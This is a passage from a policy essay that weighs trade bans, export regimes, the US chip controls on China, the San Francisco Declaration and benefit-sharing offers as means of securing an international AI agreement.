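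Membership became universal in 2009, but the trade bans can still matter when the parties add new chemicals. Under the text published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical is treated as a non-party for trade in it. The WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* counted 50 parties that had yet to ratify the latest amendment, agreed in 2016. An AI agreement could use the same method when it tightened a test. A state that rejected the new version would then lose market access only for the models that version covered.

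### Trade limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, divides dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, explain the rules for trade with states outside the treaty.

| Schedule | Examples | Trade with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas | None |
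| 2: some peaceful uses | Thiodiglycol, used in dyeing textiles | None since April 2000 |
| 3: large-scale commercial uses | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies who will use the chemical and for what, and that nobody will pass it on |

Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention enforces the limits through its own laws. U.S. federal regulations, published in the eCFR, prohibit exports of Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the treaty. Before the Senate approved the treaty, American companies risked being shut out themselves. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that staying outside could put $600 million a year at risk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC*. In a letter quoted in the Federation's *Business backs the CWC*, the association's president, Fred Webber, urged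 senators to act. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* opposed the treaty but accepted that exporters would face stricter limits if the United States did not ratify. The Senate gave its consent on 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect.

The companies' warnings probably helped, but the amount at stake was only about 1% of the industry's $60 billion in exports. Senators were also deciding whether the treaty would make the country safer, and most of their debate was about security.

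The convention now has 193 parties. Rautenbach and Kumar, who work for the organisation that administers it, believe that the trade measures helped prevent proliferation and attract members. But joining did not always change a government's behaviour. Syria joined in 2013, and the organisation's investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017. North Korea, which has never joined, trades so little that losing access to markets is not much of a threat.

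Dividing products into schedules would suit AI better than a blanket ban. Certified states could refuse an uncertified state's most capable models, accept its translation software, and require assurances about how anything in between would be used. Governments would still need to agree on a test for deciding which category a model belonged in.

### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its assessors examine each country's laws and how well those laws work. Countries with serious weaknesses that they have promised to fix go on a public "grey list", and those that do not cooperate go on a "black list".

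Grey-listing penalises a country through the reactions of foreign banks, although it imposes no formal restriction. Dealing with a listed country means more checks for these banks and a greater risk of trouble with their own regulators, so some reduce credit, delay payments or end relationships with local banks.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) estimated the cost by comparing financial flows immediately before and after each listing was published, and by measuring changes over the surrounding quarters. Across the two methods, inflows fell by 1.2–2.6% of quarterly GDP, which would be $300–650 million a quarter for a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion. When a country left the list, only 40–70% of the lost inflows returned, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships. A government deciding whether to reform would therefore expect to recover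 only part of what it had lost.

Earlier results were mixed. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, also found a large fall in inflows, but a 2009 study of 38 tax havens found little effect. Lagarda and Verastegui, who review the 2009 study, suspect that annual data hid some of the response, since banks may start to withdraw while the FATF is still assessing a country. For the same reason, the drop in inflows when a listing is published may understate the total effect.

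Governments did change their laws. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. It is harder to tell whether criminals launder less money. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. An IAIO could face the same problem if a state passed a model licensing law but never refused a licence.

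### Software that crosses borders

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of refrigerators, but anyone can download an openly released model. None of the three precedents solves this problem. Governments could restrict trade with the state that allowed the release, but they could not recall the copies. The threat of trade restrictions can therefore only help by deterring a release, and only if the developer or its government has foreign sales to lose.

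Cloud services are easier to control because the provider needs paying customers. The EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, an EU statement to the UN's Global Dialogue, describes the EU's AI rules as uniform across its single market. Those rules also bind foreign companies that sell there. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares national AI policies, counts market-access arrangements for cross-border AI services as part of a country's capacity to enforce its rules.

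The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the most useful precedent. Money crosses borders as easily as data, but it passes through banks that regulators can punish. Cloud companies, app stores and payment firms could play a similar role for AI. A determined individual would still get around them, but a hospital or an insurance company probably would not try to.

Products made with the help of AI are a harder case. A drug designed with an uncertified model looks like any other drug, just as a circuit board cleaned with CFCs looked like any other circuit board. Trager and colleagues point to forestry, where auditors track certified timber from owner to owner, but a company could use a foreign model for an hour and leave no record. Even for chemicals shipped in drums, the quantities that exporters and importers declare under the Chemical Weapons Convention often do not match. Certified states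 would do better to restrict models, AI services and products that contain a model, but not products merely designed with one.

### Challenges under trade law

A state that lost market access might complain to the WTO. Trager and colleagues expect the restrictions to survive such a challenge, because trade agreements for goods and services allow measures necessary to protect human life and contain security exceptions. To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO judges weigh the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

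It would be easy to establish that preventing a catastrophe is important. It would be harder for a scheme that certifies states to rule out a less restrictive alternative, because a careful developer in an uncertified state could argue that testing its model would protect the public just as well as banning it, with less harm to trade. The Montreal Protocol's exemption for outsiders that met its limits suggests admitting a company from an uncertified state if it accepts full monitoring by the IAIO. This would weaken the pressure on the company's government but make the ban easier to defend.

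Governments would also have to apply the same rules to their own developers. In a 2005 case about American restrictions on online gambling, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the United States needed the restrictions to protect public morals, but found that it had not shown that it applied them equally to domestic companies taking bets on horse races. An AI ban that exempted local developers would invite the same objection.

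No government has brought a WTO case against the Montreal Protocol's trade bans. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the bans are lawful under WTO rules, since almost every country that might have complained eventually joined the protocol.

### Rules that poorer states did not write

The FATF's record supports this objection. The G7 and a few other, mostly wealthy, countries founded it, while inflows after grey-listing fell mainly in emerging and developing economies. Some of the people who lost access to credit or foreign payments had nothing to do with money laundering.

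Trager and colleagues would give states without frontier developers seats on the IAIO's board, and they suggest that the organisation could monitor companies on behalf of governments that cannot afford their own agency. In aviation, for example, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to Kyrgyzstan to train its officials after a 2016 audit found problems there.

The Chemical Weapons Convention contains a simpler remedy. A state with no chemical weapons and no declarable chemical plants needs only a minimum set of laws. Most countries have no company that could train a frontier model, so the IAIO could certify them on similar terms, provided they agreed to report any large data centre built on their territory. It would then fully assess only the few states where a failure of regulation would be dangerous. Poorer countries would still have to give up cheap products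 from uncertified states, and the Montreal Protocol's experience with India and China suggests that some would want to be paid for this.

### If the United States or China refuses

The precedents are least helpful for the case in which a very powerful state refuses to take part. The United States was a leading supporter of the Montreal Protocol and helped to found the FATF, and neither the United States nor China has ever been on the grey list. The Chemical Weapons Convention did threaten American exporters, who lobbied for ratification. But the American government had already signed the treaty and wanted to join it, so the companies did not have to overcome the government's opposition.

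American AI developers might lobby in the same way if they risked losing customers in Europe and Asia. But a country that barred American models could deprive its own companies of some of the best tools available. Korean refrigerators would be easier to replace, because a country could buy refrigerators elsewhere. The threat to bar American models would be more believable if certified states had good models of their own.

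Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. This would give Washington and Beijing more influence over the standards, but both governments would still have to want common standards. Trager and colleagues recognise that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than they did on aviation or nuclear power, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the two governments as moving further apart in 2026.

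A smaller group of states could start without the United States and China, as Trager and colleagues also propose, and use the prospect of exclusion to encourage a broader deal. But the two countries might respond with certificates of their own. Each could then open its market to its partners on its own terms, and neither would lose much by rejecting the other's standards.

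## Do export controls support an agreement or stand in its way?

A scheme that certifies states would limit what its members buy from outsiders, whereas export controls limit what they sell. These laws prohibit sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad without a licence, and they already exist for AI. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan using printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Since October 2022 the United States has used its position in this supply chain to keep the best chips from China.

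China wants the chips that the controls restrict, so the United States could offer them in return for China accepting safety rules. But China sees the controls as an attempt to hold it back, which makes it suspicious of any rule the United States proposes.

### How governments control exports together

One country's export control achieves little if the buyer can get the same product from another country, so supplier governments coordinate. Suppose a Japanese company wants to sell a precision machine tool to a factory that may be making missile parts.

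1. Japan and its partners have a shared list of sensitive goods, which says how accurate a machine tool must be before the controls apply.
2. Japanese officials decide whether to license the sale under Japanese law. No international body issues licences.
3. If Japan refuses, it notifies its partners, so that a German supplier does not unknowingly take the order.
4. The partners agree by consensus on changes to the list and on new members, so any one of them can block either.

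Four arrangements have worked roughly like this. None rests on a treaty.

| Arrangement | Aim | Members | Who decides on a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom (1950–94) | Deny military technology to the Soviet bloc and China | 17 at the end: NATO without Iceland, plus Japan and Australia | Any member could veto another's sale of a listed item |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (since 1975) | Stop nuclear exports from contributing to weapons | 48, including the US, Russia and China | Each government, which consults first if another has refused the same sale |
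| Missile Technology Control Regime (since 1987) | Limit the spread of missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction | 35, including the US and Russia but not China | Each government, with the same duty to consult |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (since 1996) | Prevent destabilising build-ups of conventional arms and related technology | 42, including the US and Russia but not China | Each government, which only has to report certain decisions |

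CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, had the strictest rules and the clearest opponent. The Soviet Union stayed well behind in computing, though central planning was probably at least as much to blame as the controls. Even so, Britain relaxed its controls on China in 1957 against American wishes, and other members followed. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines for shaping quieter submarine propellers, after telling Japanese officials they were a simpler model. The licensing system did not catch the sale, and an employee of a trading company involved in it exposed it.

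While CoCom restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union, its main target, the Soviet Union still signed several arms control treaties with the United States, including the 1972 treaty on missile defences and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. So a government can negotiate with a rival while denying it technology. But those treaties limited weapons that both sides could already make. An AI agreement would limit what China does with a technology whose best components it cannot yet make, and China could reasonably suspect that the limits were another way to deny it the technology.

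The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the more useful precedent because its members sell nuclear technology as well as withhold it. It began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Since 1992 its members have agreed to supply reactors and fuel to a state without nuclear weapons only if that state opens all its nuclear activities to international inspectors. Japan and South Korea built large nuclear industries under inspection. But the group exempted India from the rule in 2008 under American pressure, and China has kept building reactors in Pakistan, claiming that the deals predate its membership. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan also bought centrifuge parts from workshops in countries with weak controls.

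The missile regime's strictest rule covers missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Argentina and South Africa gave up missile programmes in the early 1990s and later joined, but both were also under direct American pressure and had new governments with less use for the missiles. North Korea and Iran kept developing missiles. China applied to join in 2004, but the members never agreed to admit it.

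Wassenaar replaced CoCom after the Cold War. It included Russia and dropped the veto over sales. A member that refuses to license a sensitive item must report the refusal within 60 days. If another member approves much the same sale within three years, it must report that too, but the sale may still go ahead. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and other members cut off its supplies, Moscow has blocked most proposals to update the lists of controlled items. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and several other members adopted matching national controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment without waiting for agreement within Wassenaar.

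Export controls on AI would face the same difficulty. A group that includes China is unlikely to approve controls aimed at China, while one that excludes it can move quickly but has no authority over China. The nuclear suppliers partly avoided this problem because the main nuclear powers all wanted to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China might similarly agree to keep dangerous AI from third parties before they could agree on limits on each other.

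### American controls on AI chips since 2022

The US Commerce Department's rule of October 2022 restricted exports of chips that passed two thresholds, one for computing speed and one for the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which computed as fast as its banned chips but exchanged data more slowly. A year later the department dropped the data threshold and limited computing performance directly. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computes far more slowly than its best chips but has plenty of memory, and so is better at running models than at training them. The US government also persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, and in December 2024 it restricted exports of the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

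In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a worldwide rule that divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. The remaining 120 or so countries were each limited to roughly 50,000 chips over about two years. A government in this middle tier could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. This was the closest the United States has come to general rules for conditional access, but the conditions covered who might obtain the chips and did not address testing the models trained on them.

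In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It called the rule too bureaucratic and said it would damage relations with the countries in the middle tier.

Policy towards China changed direction even more often. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, then reversed the decision three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump offered China the H200, which has about six times the H20's computing performance, in return for a 25% share, but did not offer Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered applications for H200-class chips case by case. It limits volumes and requires the chips to be tested in the United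 States, but sets no conditions on the safety of what Chinese developers do with them.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, later pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

In November 2026 the same office also tightened controls on chips sent to overseas data centres. Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced chips could still rent them in data centres abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that supply substantial computing power to Chinese firms. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also adds licence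 requirements for five more countries.

Press reports differed on when this rule took effect. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gave a date 90 days away, but the export control office said the rule took effect on 19 November (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). The 90 days seem to be a grace period. Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, and shipments already on their way can arrive until 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name.

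In December 2026, a Chinese company may be able to buy an H200 with American approval, but a foreign company that rents chips to it needs a licence to let it use restricted ones in bulk. Each rule can be defended on its own, but together they make it hard for anyone in Beijing to tell what the United States is trying to prevent.

### Have the controls slowed China?

Smuggling has weakened the controls considerably. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little anyone knows about the scale of the smuggling. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis now estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. An H100, the leading chip of 2023,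 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them, or fewer of the larger chips that Nvidia has sold since.

Some of the trade may have gone through companies that looked respectable. EconoTimes reports that House Democrats have requested records of a US investigation into whether chips were diverted through Megaspeed, a data centre business in Singapore. They want to know whether officials mishandled the investigation.

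Chinese factories still make far fewer advanced chips than China's developers want. SMIC, the country's leading manufacturer, cannot buy ASML's best machines, so it uses older ones, which is slower and wastes more chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In December, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations forecast that Huawei's total output of AI computing power would go from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was improving its chips and expanding production faster. Both men had reason to stress China's weakness, Kessler because he ran the controls and McGuire because he was arguing to keep them. But few outside analysts thought Huawei was close to matching Nvidia.

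The controls have also brought customers to Huawei. Chinese technology companies used to prefer Nvidia's chips and software, and many had no reason to help a local supplier catch up. In 2025 Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip even after Washington allowed them, and told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls, but they made the cost much easier to justify.

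The effect on Chinese models is harder to measure because nobody can observe how they would have developed without the controls. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the leading American models by an average of seven months since 2023. Opponents of the controls see this small gap as a sign of failure. Supporters reply that without the controls there might be no gap.

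DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models alarmed American investors in January 2025, gives some support to each side. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just within the 2022 thresholds. This suggests that the rule was badly drawn and DeepSeek's engineers were skilful, but it doesn't show what the company could do under a rule that worked. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. A developer short of chips can also run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, effects that its best model's test scores don't measure.

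Copying may also account for part of the seven months. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which is much cheaper than discovering how to produce those answers. Companies openly distill their own models, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

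If distillation accounts for much of China's progress, chip controls may have slowed original Chinese research more than the gap suggests. They would also leave a large loophole, since a distiller needs a model's answers and not the chips that produced them. Developers can respond by blocking accounts and hiding their models' intermediate reasoning. But outside testers also want to see that reasoning, so hiding it could make an agreement harder to check unless developers give safety institutes access.

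A treaty might have to address distillation. If a developer in one country halts a dangerous model after release, a rival that has already copied the dangerous ability through distillation can carry on using it. But American companies have a commercial interest in calling every unauthorised copy a security threat, and a general ban on distillation would protect their sales as well as everyone's safety.

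### The San Francisco Declaration

Washington added a political agreement among its partners on 15 November 2026, when the United States and nine other governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The other nine are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, according to the State Department release quoted in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

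Some early reports gave nine names. Park (2026), writing in Korean for the news site iNews24, followed the *Financial Times* and left out Singapore. Jacob Helberg, the US official who convened the meeting, expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and other European countries to sign the following week, but on 25 November a Chinese state newspaper still reported nine US partners.

The declaration is part of a larger American initiative called Pax Silica. Seven countries signed the first Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025), and the EU joined them in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries in the initiative, plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean considers it the best group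 available for the job, but reports complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

The San Francisco text calls for its signatories to protect sensitive technology, including materials, software and know-how, whose theft or transfer could give a hostile party a military advantage or undue economic power. It also calls for them to protect infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. The signatories want stronger enforcement of their national rules and propose five working groups, including one on security and resilience. They have not agreed on a list of controlled goods or promised to tell each other about refused licences, so they do not yet have an export control regime like the four older ones. Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of the most important suppliers, were not among the ten signatories.

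Funding is also uncertain. The State Department announced in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. It also offered up to $50 million for a "Silicon Highway", a system starting in Panama that would verify shipments cryptographically and identify suspicious cargo. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much of the fund Congress had provided, and could not confirm that anyone had won the Panama contract.

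The declaration does not name China, but everyone involved understood that it concerned China. Asked about it the next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said there should be "no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings", according to the ministry's transcript of its 16 November 2026 press conference. Her response was fairly mild. Xi and Trump were about to meet in Shenzhen, and Mao did not say whether Xi would raise the matter.

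Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) was blunter, calling the pact a blockade of the AI supply chain. It predicted that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and lose the signatories' own companies a large market. The last point is certainly true for Nvidia. The paper's appeal to openness is less persuasive because China also restricts exports when it suits Beijing, as it has with rare earths, the metals needed for magnets and many electronic parts.

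### Do controls make an agreement more likely?

The best argument for export controls is that China has few other reasons to accept limits on frontier AI from a rival that is ahead. Tariffs alone would probably not persuade it. Several years of access to the best chips might, but only if the seller could otherwise withhold them.

Controls may also reduce risk-taking in a race, since a leader with a larger lead can take more care, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. If chip controls widen the American lead, developers in the United States could use the extra time for safety work, but nothing obliges them to. If they use it to build more powerful models instead, the wider lead is no safer than a narrow one, and it may leave China more willing to cut corners, like the players who fell behind in the laboratory race.

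A less disputed advantage is that licensing creates records. A licence names the buyer, the number of chips and their destination, which treaty inspectors would need to know. Some bills in Congress would also require chips to report their location. One way to do this is for a server in a known place to send the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and measure the delay. The message cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. A server in Singapore could then confirm that a chip had not moved to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, but the delay would not show what the chip was computing.

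But smuggling works against this. The owner of a smuggled chip has good reason to hide it, so a widely evaded control may leave inspectors knowing less about Chinese computing power than open sales would. The new rule on renting may have a similar effect. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to do more of their training at home and to use foreign data centres for running finished models, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The training runs that are most important to detect under a treaty would then take place in China, where American officials have little visibility.

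Critics of the controls worry more about trust. In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule, Jake Sullivan, then the US National Security Advisor, said that America had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Chinese officials can reasonably conclude that the aim is to keep China behind. When American negotiators later propose a limit on training runs, their Chinese counterparts will ask whether it has the same aim. In September 2026 the two governments left export controls out of their talks on AI incidents, which probably helped the talks but postponed the subject on which each has most to offer the other.

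The controls also encourage other countries to impose their own. In October 2025 China announced sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports, which would have hurt manufacturers around the world. When Trump and Xi met three weeks later, China agreed to suspend them for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its blacklists to the subsidiaries of listed companies. So even the United States and China can bargain over export controls. But each side gave up only a recent threat, and neither accepted any new obligation.

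Nvidia and its supporters in the Trump administration take a third position. They want to sell China good chips, though not the best ones, so that Chinese developers keep depending on American hardware and software. If this worked, Washington would keep its leverage while earning money from the sales. Beijing's reaction to the H20 suggests it would only partly work, because a government that tells its companies not to buy is willing to make sacrifices for independence. The argument is stronger for companies than for the state, since many Chinese developers would still choose Nvidia if both governments let them.

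### From denial to conditional access

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposes using control of the chip supply to uphold shared commitments on AI, rather than making denial the goal. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Members of a coalition led by the United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe AI with others, and coordinate to prevent outside states from undermining those two commitments. They could prevent this by withholding chips.

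O'Keefe has the suppliers bind themselves first. This order matters because the nuclear powers never accepted the full inspections they demanded of their customers, and other states have resented it ever since. A chip coalition that tested Chinese models but not American ones would repeat that mistake, and China is powerful enough to refuse the tests.

O'Keefe's plan starts with allies, and extending it to China would be a much larger step. The United States might offer China an agreed number of advanced chips a year. China would place them in declared data centres, report training runs above a compute threshold, and have models from those runs tested to the same standard as American ones. The United States would deliver the chips every few months and withhold the next delivery after a serious violation. China would keep the chips it had already received, so each delivery would have to be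 small compared with the total still to come. Chips also become outdated within a few years, which would give China a continuing reason to comply.

A simple example with invented numbers shows what the value of such an offer depends on. Suppose China can make 300,000 advanced chips a year and smuggle in 200,000, and the agreement would let it buy a million legally in return for ending the smuggling.

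| Situation | Chips a year without an agreement | With an agreement | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500,000 | 1,300,000 | 160% |
| Customs officers stop all smuggling first | 300,000 | 1,300,000 | 333% |
| Chinese production triples first | 1,100,000 | 1,900,000 | 73% |
| The US already sells 600,000 without safety conditions | 1,100,000 | 1,300,000 | 18% |

In this example, better enforcement doubles the value of the offer, and Chinese production roughly halves it. Sales without conditions reduce it most, because China then already has most of what the agreement would give it. Washington gives up some of its leverage over AI safety when it allows H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue. How much it gives up depends on how many chips it approves and how many Beijing lets companies buy.

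The third row implies that the offer will eventually lose its value, though nobody knows when. If McGuire's forecast is right, China will remain short of computing power for years and the United States has time to wait. If Huawei and SMIC do better than expected, the United States will get less in return for the same offer each year. American officials are tempted to wait in either case, because controls seem too valuable to trade away while they are working and seem to have little bargaining value left once they are failing.

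The United States has serious reasons to object to supplying China with more chips. They would narrow the gap between the two countries, and in the race models, close rivals are the most likely to cut corners on safety. If an agreement collapsed after three years, the United States would face a stronger competitor that it had supplied itself. The Chinese military could also use the chips, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is used for translation or for planning cyberattacks. Small deliveries limit the risk of strengthening a competitor, but detecting military use would require a level of access to data centres that China has never given foreign inspectors at any comparable facility.

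### What China would need to believe

The offer would work only if Beijing believed that the chips would keep coming, and the United States has a poor record of keeping its export policy stable. Within about a year it approved the H20, stopped it, allowed it again for a fee and then offered a much better chip. Biden's worldwide export rule lasted four months. A later president could cancel an agreement just as quickly, and Congress could block sales that a president had promised. A treaty approved by the Senate would be more reassuring than an executive promise, but far harder to get. Large early deliveries would also help, but they would increase the risk to the United States.

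China would also have to trust the chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 could be tracked or switched off remotely. Nvidia said that it could not. The location check that American legislators want would confirm China's suspicion, unless it were part of a deal that let Chinese engineers examine how it worked. A remote off switch would make the American threat to punish violations more believable, but it would probably make the chips unacceptable to China, because the United States could disable hardware used by Chinese hospitals and banks during a crisis over Taiwan.

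The agreement would also have to define what counts as a violation. If Washington could stop deliveries over trade, human rights or Taiwan, China would be accepting general dependence on the United States rather than a rule about AI. The agreement would need a narrow list of reasons for suspending deliveries, based on tests that Chinese experts had helped to write, and someone other than the American government would have to judge whether a reason applied. The United States would find that last condition very hard to accept, because it firmly rejects outside judgement of its security measures at the WTO.

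Finally, Beijing would have to believe that complying would not leave China permanently behind the United States. Equal limits on American developers would be the strongest evidence, since a state that only wanted to stay ahead would not slow its own companies.

The two governments could test some of this without a treaty. American officials already review H200 export applications one at a time and attach conditions to them. For a single large order, they could also require the buyer to report its biggest training runs and let Chinese and American institutes run the same agreed test on the resulting models. If Beijing refused, the United States would lose one sale. If it accepted, the two countries would have a first example of trading chips for safety measures, on a scale small enough that cheating by either side would not do the other serious harm.

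## What can be offered to states that do not lead in AI?

Most states have no company that could train a frontier model, but an AI agreement would still require them to report large data centres, turn away developers seeking lax rules, and perhaps stop buying cheap AI products from states outside the agreement. Benefit sharing is the usual proposal for making this worthwhile for them.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three motives for sharing the benefits of AI. Some people want faster growth in poorer countries. Others want those countries to build and regulate AI for themselves and depend less on foreign companies. Leading states may want allies, customers or support for safety rules. The last two motives conflict, because a leading state that can switch off another country's AI has a good way to enforce a treaty, but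 the other country remains dependent on foreign AI.

### What a leading state could take back

The possible offers fall into three groups: access to models and computing power, money and training, and a share in joint research.

Access to AI models can be worth a lot to people who could not otherwise afford it. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries, according to Dennis and colleagues. But about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. Many people who are offline would need electricity and a network before they could use a free model.

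Money is more flexible, since a government can spend it on whatever it needs. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reached a noticeable share of the world economy. This is a weak incentive to join a treaty because the money may never come. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to its non-profit parent, then dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

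For an agreement, it matters what happens to each offer when a state breaks the rules.

| Offer | What the giver can withdraw | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | All further use, at once | Work already done with it, including answers that could train a copy |
| Cloud computing | All further use, at once | Any models it has trained and downloaded |
| Chips | Later deliveries | The chips, until they are outdated |
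| A model released for download | Nothing | The model |
| Money | Later instalments | Whatever it has received |
| Training | Later places | The skills |
| Joint research | Its seat and its scientists' access | What its scientists have learned |

Online access looks like the best incentive, but the threat to withdraw it is weaker when states have good alternatives. Dennis and colleagues observe that most of the world can already download free models not far behind the best ones. A state cut off from an American service could switch to one of these and lose some months of progress.

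### Nuclear technology for renouncing the bomb

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains the best-known bargain of this kind. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge, without specifying a sum or a timetable.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides some of this help through its technical cooperation programme. It trains radiotherapy staff, for example, and in the 1990s it helped eradicate the tsetse fly from Zanzibar's main island by releasing sterile males. In the early 2020s the agency asked its members for voluntary contributions of about €90 million a year, and they usually paid more than 90% of that. About 150 countries and territories received help, an average of about €600,000 each.

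Sums like these cannot explain much of why almost every state has joined the treaty. The agency also helps members that never joined the treaty, such as Pakistan, so a state does not have to renounce nuclear weapons to qualify. Withdrawing the help has not achieved much either. After the UN Security Council restricted nuclear cooperation with Iran in December 2006, the IAEA's board froze or limited 22 of its 55 projects there, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

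Some of the help may even have encouraged weapons programmes. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in 2014 that states receiving the agency's assistance with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making and reprocessing fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. In 2009, Matthew Fuhrmann had reported a similar link for nuclear cooperation agreements between states. The assistance may not be the cause, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for this kind of help. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek weapons, partly because such programmes make secret weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more costly.

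Even so, the fuel cycle finding suggests distinguishing between access to AI applications and the ability to train frontier models. A radiotherapy machine gives a country the benefit of nuclear science without the means to make a weapon. An AI system that reads X-rays could likewise give it the benefit of AI without the ability to train a frontier model, which is closer to the ability to enrich uranium.

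### The Montreal Protocol's fund

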